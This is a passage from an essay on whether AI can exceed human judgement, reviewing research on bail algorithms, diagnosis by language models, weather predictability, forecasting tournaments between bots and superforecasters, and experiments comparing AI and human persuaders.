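A poor prediction can still be useful. If a department admits the top tenth of its applicants and abilities follow a bell curve, the average student admitted will be 1.75 × r standard deviations above the average applicant, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ability. The committee's correlation of 0.19 gives an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations, while the 0.48 from equal weights gives 0.84, almost half of what perfect foresight would give. These figures are illustrative, since Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with later success for only 23 students.

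### Judges and bail

In New York City, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 of these decisions. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, using facts such as age, current charge and criminal record.

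Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is missing from the data, such as threatening behaviour in court. If the researchers had assumed that jailed defendants were no riskier than released ones with similar records, they might have given the program too much credit.

They partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar cases because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The outcomes of the program's 80 are all known because the lenient judge released them.

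In a simulation of the whole city, the program could cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without more failures to appear. The simulation relies on assumptions about jailed defendants, and a real court might not follow the program's advice. But some of the judges' mistakes are visible without a simulation. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

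Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the judges, much as Goldberg had modelled psychologists. They concluded that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were informative. They found similar results in a national dataset.

### A commercial tool against untrained people

In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them seven facts about each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

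| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 55% |
| Average individual volunteer | 62% |
| COMPAS, which can use up to 137 facts | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 volunteers | 67% |
| Formula using only age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

The differences between the last three are small enough that they could be due to chance. Dressel and Farid's volunteers had a different task from the judges in the bail study, where a program easily beat the professionals, so the two results may not conflict. The volunteers received a short list of relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges have to pick out the relevant facts in a busy courtroom and seldom get such prompt feedback. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback and with other kinds of information, and formulas often did better than people.

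These very different methods are each correct about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the available facts limit their accuracy. A more intelligent reader of the same list would probably not predict much better. The recorded outcome is also an imprecise measure of reoffending, because it depends partly on whom the police catch.

### How well anyone can predict a life

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested the limit of prediction more directly with the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and recorded 12,942 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave 160 teams these data and, for half of the families, six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills. The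 teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect entry would have an R² of 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if every guess were the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

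The teams used many different methods, and their predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the truth. This is good evidence that the methods of the time could not have predicted much better from these data. It does not show that 80% of the variation in grades is irreducible error, because the surveys may have missed important facts, such as a helpful neighbour. The teams could also have overlooked real patterns, since they had six times as many variables as families to learn from. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported interviews with some of the families and concluded that both problems contributed.

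The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues have proposed a way to separate a weak theory from an unpredictable outcome. They define a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − irreducible error).

The naive error is the error of a simple guess, such as the average. If the naive error is 0.25, the theory's error is 0.21, and the irreducible error is 0.20, then the theory has removed 0.04 of the 0.05 that could be removed. It is therefore 80% complete, although it has removed only 16% of the naive error. Such a theory predicts badly but has little room to improve without new information.

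Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the irreducible error using data in which the same situation occurs many times. If hundreds of people say how much they would pay for the same lottery ticket, someone who knows only which ticket it is can do no better than predict the average answer for each person. The remaining differences between people are irreducible given that information. The researchers found that an established theory of risky choices was about 95% complete for such lotteries, while theories of how people make up "random" coin tosses were much less complete.

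The same method would not work for the Fragile Families data. Eleven yes-or-no questions divide people into 2,048 groups, about one for each family whose outcomes the teams could see. With thousands of variables, no two families are alike, so there are no groups of identical families whose outcomes can be averaged. Researchers can measure how accurately the best known method predicts, but a better one might exist.

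### Language models and doctors

Diagnosis is a harder test for Meehl's argument, because a doctor must choose among thousands of diseases and decide what to ask and which tests to order. Language models can also do these tasks, because they work with ordinary text.

In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program began with a short description and had to request more details and tests, each at a price. On 56 recent cases, 21 doctors averaged 20% correct, while Microsoft's system, which used several language-model roles to check one another, got about 80% and spent less on tests. But the doctors were generalists facing unusually hard cases, without the colleagues, books and search engines they would normally use.

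Peter Brodeur and colleagues used more typical patients. They gave OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and two experienced doctors the written records of 76 people who had come to a Boston emergency department. Other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing their source. The table shows how often the diagnosis was exactly right or very close.

| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
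|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| At admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The sample is so small that o1's lead over the first doctor at admission amounts to only two patients. The first doctor gained 24 percentage points from the extra information, twice o1's lead on arrival. Newer models would probably do better, but they too would be limited to the information in the notes.

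A model's accuracy on written cases may also be a poor guide to how much it helps in practice. Robert Korom and colleagues studied an OpenAI system that checked clinicians' decisions during almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi in 2025. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not clearly differ in how they felt afterwards.

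In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to identify medical conditions from written scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used other sources. The users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. Much of the room for improvement was therefore in how users and models communicated, not in the models' medical knowledge.

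### Sotala's case for large headroom

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses research on expertise to argue that AI could improve substantially on human judgement. Like the AI Futures Project, he accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to place them at the human level. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who in 1992 listed clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and parole officers under "bad performance". People in such jobs rarely get clear feedback, so practice teaches them little.

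Sotala adds that people can imagine only about three causes interacting over six steps, while a computer model can handle thousands of variables. The size of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy also limit human intelligence, and neither is related to how useful greater intelligence would be.

The studies of formulas support Sotala's claim that many experts are well below the ceiling. But Shanteau's list cannot show how high the ceiling is, because experts may perform badly either because they misuse their information or because the task is close to impossible. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who said experts fail at long-term political forecasts for the latter reason. A lack of feedback would also hamper an AI. The bail program could learn only because the courts had recorded hundreds of thousands of outcomes.

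These tests give little support to his point about the number of causes. Two facts predicted reoffending as well as a tool that could use 137, and predictions from four variables were nearly as accurate as the best predictions from 12,942. In a study of bankruptcies that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly. In these cases the experts had a lot of room to improve, but a very simple rule could achieve most of the known improvement.

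In the revised version of his paper, Sotala asks how much better AI could become at learning from small amounts of data. The Fragile Families teams may have missed patterns because their methods could not learn enough from 2,000 examples. An AI that already understood family life might learn more from the same examples, but the results of the challenge do not show how much more.

He makes a stronger case that a capable AI could find new sources of information. Weather forecasting relied largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Sotala also cites software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. A bail program with access to similar records might outperform one that uses only age and criminal history, but it would considerably reduce defendants' privacy.

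## Forecasting the weather and world events

Weather is a rare case in which scientists have used physics to estimate how far ahead anyone could predict. Nobody has done this for elections, wars or interest rates, so researchers can only compare forecasters with one another. In the past few years, they have included AI systems in these comparisons.

### Why weather forecasts run out

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which a computer model projects forward. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day and a half, it is about a thousand times as large after 15 days.

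Better measurements delay the point at which the error makes the forecast useless. If errors double every d days, dividing the initial error by k gains

extra days = d × log₂(k).

| New initial error, as a share of the old one | Extra days, if errors double every 1.5 days |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 5 |
| 1/1,000 | 15 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 30 |

Each additional 15 days of forecast therefore requires measurements a thousand times as precise. But by this arithmetic, precise enough measurements would still allow a forecast of any length.

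In 1969, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is an absolute limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error about one cloud soon spoils the forecast of a thunderstorm, and later the forecast of the weather system around it. Finer measurements remove the errors at one scale, but the smaller errors that remain quickly grow to replace them.

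Suppose that errors take five days to spread from large storm systems to weather patterns twice as wide. In a standard theory of turbulence, each step between scales half as large takes about 63% as long, so the next steps down take 3.1 days, 2.0 days and so on. If measurements are so fine that errors must climb five steps, the forecast lasts 12.2 days. With ten steps it lasts 13.4 days, and with infinitely many it lasts

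5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five days in this example are only illustrative, but the sum stays finite whatever the first number is.

The usual estimate of the limit on weather forecasting is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 model illustrated chaos well but left out processes that matter for estimating the limit, as he later acknowledged. More realistic models have raised the estimate somewhat. One study found that cutting today's initial errors by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations that started from almost identical states, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after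 more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states cancels some of the random error and can give some skill for up to about 23 days.

### AI weather models and the two-week limit

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, learned to forecast from decades of past weather instead of from the equations of physics. It beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since 2025. Like physics-based models, AI models need an estimate of current conditions, and so far they have mainly made forecasts more accurate and require less computing within the usual two-week range.

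Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting state to reduce the error. The adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the error fell by at least 77% in every forecast.

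For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones were after five. They stayed above a common threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim's experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from at least one starting state. But their method uses the later weather to find that state, so no forecaster could have used it at the time, and the experiment does not show that anyone could identify the state in advance. The version of GraphCast they used divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. Lorenz's argument depends on errors at scales smaller than these squares,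 so the experiment does not refute it. Vonich and Hakim apply their findings only to large weather patterns.

Part of the improvement came from cancelling out GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the largest drop in its error was 21%, on the fourth day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the accepted changes were closer to real corrections of the atmospheric data.

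Two weeks is still a reasonable guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast day-to-day weather in practice. It is less certain as a ceiling, because scientists calculated it with imperfect models, and a better model may change the estimate.

### Experts and superforecasters

Meteorologists can run a model thousands of times from slightly different starting states to see how far the results spread. But nobody can rerun an election, politics has no known equations, and people may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. The history of political forecasting is mostly one of finding people who could forecast better than those before them.

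In the 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 of them. The forecasts were, on average, only slightly more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple statistical extrapolations. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones. Accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

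From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Each year the project named the best 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain. Tetlock later reported that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary participants did 100 days ahead.

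The professional experts had therefore been well below the ceiling. Careful people improved on their forecasts without a new theory of politics, by working in groups, updating their forecasts often and tracking their accuracy.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events.

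The AIs and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the benchmark has to allow for difficulty. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that, for market questions, the benchmark takes the forecaster's Brier score (the average squared error) and subtracts the score the market price would have earned on the same questions. A negative result means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. The 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, the answers to 57 of their market questions were known. On these, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

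In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points across both kinds of question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated that this gap equalled about a year of progress and that AI would close it in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

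AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

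The institute found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). This result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' interval ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The two scores differ by less than a third of the distance from either score to the edge of its interval.

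### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots. The organisers used the other questions to choose the ten bots for the bot team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

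The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't. The second score is based on the 20% and 30% chances they gave the event of not happening. If the true chance is 80%, the bots' average score is −2.6.

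| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave an 80% probability to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 65%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would give it 79%.

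*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, and the last interval in the table follows from it. Two equally good teams could easily differ by that much by chance, but the interval also includes real leads of several points for either side.

People still rank higher individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. The bots did better as a team partly because taking the median of their forecasts cancels out some of their separate mistakes. Adding weaker bots erases that gain, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

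In the table, the bots fell further behind during the first four seasons, although the intervals are so wide that their true standing may not have changed. They then caught up almost completely within a year. A line drawn through the first four results would have predicted that the gap would keep widening.

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places.

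### Objections to the comparisons

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions and disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomised trials had shown that teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published the results by early December.

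The Metaculus results partly answer this objection. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that its professionals led "by a large margin". On 2 September, Metaculus published its analysis of the spring season under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. ForecastBench and Metaculus now give roughly the same result with different questions, scoring rules and human forecasters, so the age of ForecastBench's human data probably does not explain its result. However, Metaculus uses a formula to combine its professionals' forecasts, and neither comparison tests the best human method, in which a team argues about the question and keeps revising its answer.

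Superforecasters in the survey also warned that ForecastBench tests so many AI systems that one may beat the human score by luck. They added that many of its questions concern finance, sport or weather, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. Good Judgment makes the same complaint about some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

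The most serious objection is that the models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. When the institute tested GPT-4.5, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Cassi's January system compared its forecasts with the market and reconsidered them when the two disagreed strongly, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

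Dominus calculated what copying would earn. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
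| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the test models were hardly better than someone who always answered 50%. They would still have done better to copy the price unchanged when they were given it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

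The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying the prices therefore does not explain why Cassi's system did as well as the superforecasters. But both were adding a small improvement to a price that other people had set, so a machine that matches people on these questions might do much worse on a question that no market covers.

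Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as evidence that AI forecasts depend on markets. The newspaper compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations referred to market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates. By itself, this result is weak evidence that the superforecasters were more skilled, because a forecaster who rounds every 92% chance up to 100% will appear more accurate than the market 92% of the time.

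The November 2026 US Senate elections were a slightly larger test of people against a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the result was still undecided. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. He won, and that race accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If he had lost, the lead would have been about 0.004 instead of 0.015. The comparison did not include an AI.

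### Whether AI has reached a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The results so far fit that prediction. The bot team has never beaten the professionals over a Metaculus season. In spring it was ahead only on questions with numerical answers. It was slightly behind on yes-or-no questions, the form in which people usually ask about wars and elections. The samples were too small to support a firm conclusion about this.

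The results also fit a rising line that is crossing the human level now. If machines were far behind in 2025 and will be far ahead in 2028, they must be about equal at some point in between. Parity would be more surprising if it had lasted for years. Bastani and colleagues expected parity in November 2026, assuming that progress would continue at the same pace. It probably came four months early, so there was no sign of a slowdown as the machines approached the best people.

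A tie between the best machines and the best people also does not show that both are near the ceiling. In the example above, a team that says 70% when the true chance is 80% scores only 2.6 points per question less than a perfect forecaster. If the professionals made an error like that on every question and the bots made none, a single season might not reveal the difference. With as much noise as in the spring and summer tournaments, a lead of 2.6 points would take between two and six seasons to reach statistical significance.

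Similarly, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there is little left to predict. On a question with a true chance of 3%, someone who forecasts 6% scores on average less than 0.001 Brier points worse than someone who forecasts 3%.

Some evidence suggests that both human and AI forecasters have room to improve. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best of them have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such surprise proves little, since one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. But chance would produce errors in both directions. If forecasters err in the same direction every year, some of their error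 is reducible, because they could correct for it.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, also doubts that AI forecasters are near their ceiling. In 2025 he thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He used to believe that forecasting depended mainly on judgement that is hard to put into numbers. He now thinks people often use judgement as a shortcut because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's AI read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. It still fails to open some web pages that people can read, and fixing this would give it more information without making it more intelligent.

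His argument is about information, so it does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that better data lower the irreducible error. His argument matters more for their comparison with human teams. Skilled forecasters already use AI for research, so a team could have much of the same information, but it could not check as many sources for as many questions.

Alexander proposed a test in July 2026. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may then be right about persuasion and research as well, at least in the near term. If AI continues far beyond the best people, we should expect the same in other skills. At the time, Astral Codex Ten put the best AIs at about 31 points on a Metaculus scale and top professionals at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would lead by about six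 points in July 2027. Alexander expected an answer to start emerging within a year and to be decisive after two.

The test is useful because both sides commit in advance, but a plateau would be harder to interpret than a clear lead. AI might stop improving because it had reached the limit of prediction, because the questions were too easy to separate good forecasters from excellent ones, or because developers had turned to other problems. If AI kept improving, that would show that people forecast below the ceiling, but it would be weaker evidence about a skill such as persuasion, where the limits may have different causes.

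Researchers could measure a ceiling directly if they could replay the same events many times. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying something close to this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Experimenters can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ. If the same position leads to war in 300 of 1,000 replays, the true chance of war is about 30%, which is the best possible forecast. Alexander describes the project as a way to test whether AIs understand cause and effect, but researchers could also use the replays to measure how far any forecaster is from the ceiling. The result would apply only to the game, which is much simpler than real politics.

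### Equal accuracy at a lower price

Even if AI never becomes more accurate than the best people, it can make their level of accuracy available to many more users. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so only a few institutions hire one, for a few important questions. He asked an AI from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. Preseen's AI said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. These forecasts could all be wrong, but someone who would have trusted the superforecaster could now get a similar answer from FutureSearch's AI in five minutes for $8.

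Low prices also make it practical to ask new kinds of questions. Suppose a government wants to know how a policy would affect the economy, and ten other yes-or-no factors could change the answer. Those factors can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. No team of people would forecast each combination separately, but at $8 each an AI could do it for about $8,200.

The quality of such forecasts is less certain. In about late 2025, the institute tested AIs on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. The AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they expected it to improve gradually. For now, AI is cheapest relative to people on the questions where nobody has yet shown that it is as accurate as they are.

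## Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Since 2025, researchers have run several large experiments in which AI systems and people compete to change strangers' minds. AI has recently won these contests even against experts, but few of the experiments involved persuading people to act against their own interest.

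### Why a ceiling is likely and its height unknown

Persuasion depends on the listener as well as the persuader. Listeners already have beliefs, often for good reasons, and they can stop listening or become suspicious. Experiments that measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 also have an arithmetic limit. If listeners start at an average of 60, nobody can raise that average by more than 40 points.

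DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether an AI persuades people less when they suspect it of bias. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the average change of mind by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People who had read it argued back more, but most of the persuasive effect remained. Knowing only that an AI wrote a message seems to matter less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that labeling a message as AI-generated is unlikely to make a substantial difference to how persuasive it is.

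Nobody has derived a maximum for persuasion as Shannon did for noisy radio links, so researchers can only compare persuaders with one another. Until 2026, they rarely compared AI with the best human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI did better than people in some studies and worse in others, and attributes much of the variation to context.

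### Debates and quizzes

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were given personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This made GPT-4 the more persuasive debater in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

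The experiment originally seemed to show that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the p-value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, so the evidence is inconclusive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers, while a human or Claude argued for one of the choices, sometimes the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

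| Quiz taker's situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70% |
| Person argues for the right answer | 78% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82% |
| Person argues for the wrong answer | 62% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55% |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. However, Claude's overall lead in getting them to follow its advice shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

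These persuaders had a reason to try hard but were not experts, so the experiment did not show whether the best human persuaders could match AI.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents. They held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

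The persuaders exchanged text messages with British adults about political issues, typically for 14 minutes. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table shows how far these adults moved towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
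| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours using a program that showed them how well each conversation had worked and what the AI would have written instead. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

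The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Persuasiveness varied little within each human group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Someone who had studied only human persuaders might have concluded that the best of them were close to the ceiling. Go professionals had likewise played at a nearly constant level for decades before AlphaGo.

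Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

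This result gives the ceiling argument some support. At human speed, the AI showed no advantage in choosing what to say, so expert debaters may be close to the limit for short, slow messages. But the researchers slowed down models that normally write at length, and a model trained to be persuasive in 50 words might do better. AIs used outside the experiment also don't have to be slowed to human speed.

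### Whether persuasiveness levels off

The clearest sign of a ceiling comes from single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 25,982 Americans to read either no message or a short political message written by a person or one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, did about as well as the leading models of early 2024, which were probably at least 20 times as large. The best-fitting curve implied that a model 100 times larger than those leading models would move opinions by only about another 1.25 points.

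The smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent messages or strayed from the topic. The curve seems to flatten mainly because once a model reliably writes clear messages on the right subject, it cannot improve in that respect. This does not show that readers can't be persuaded further.

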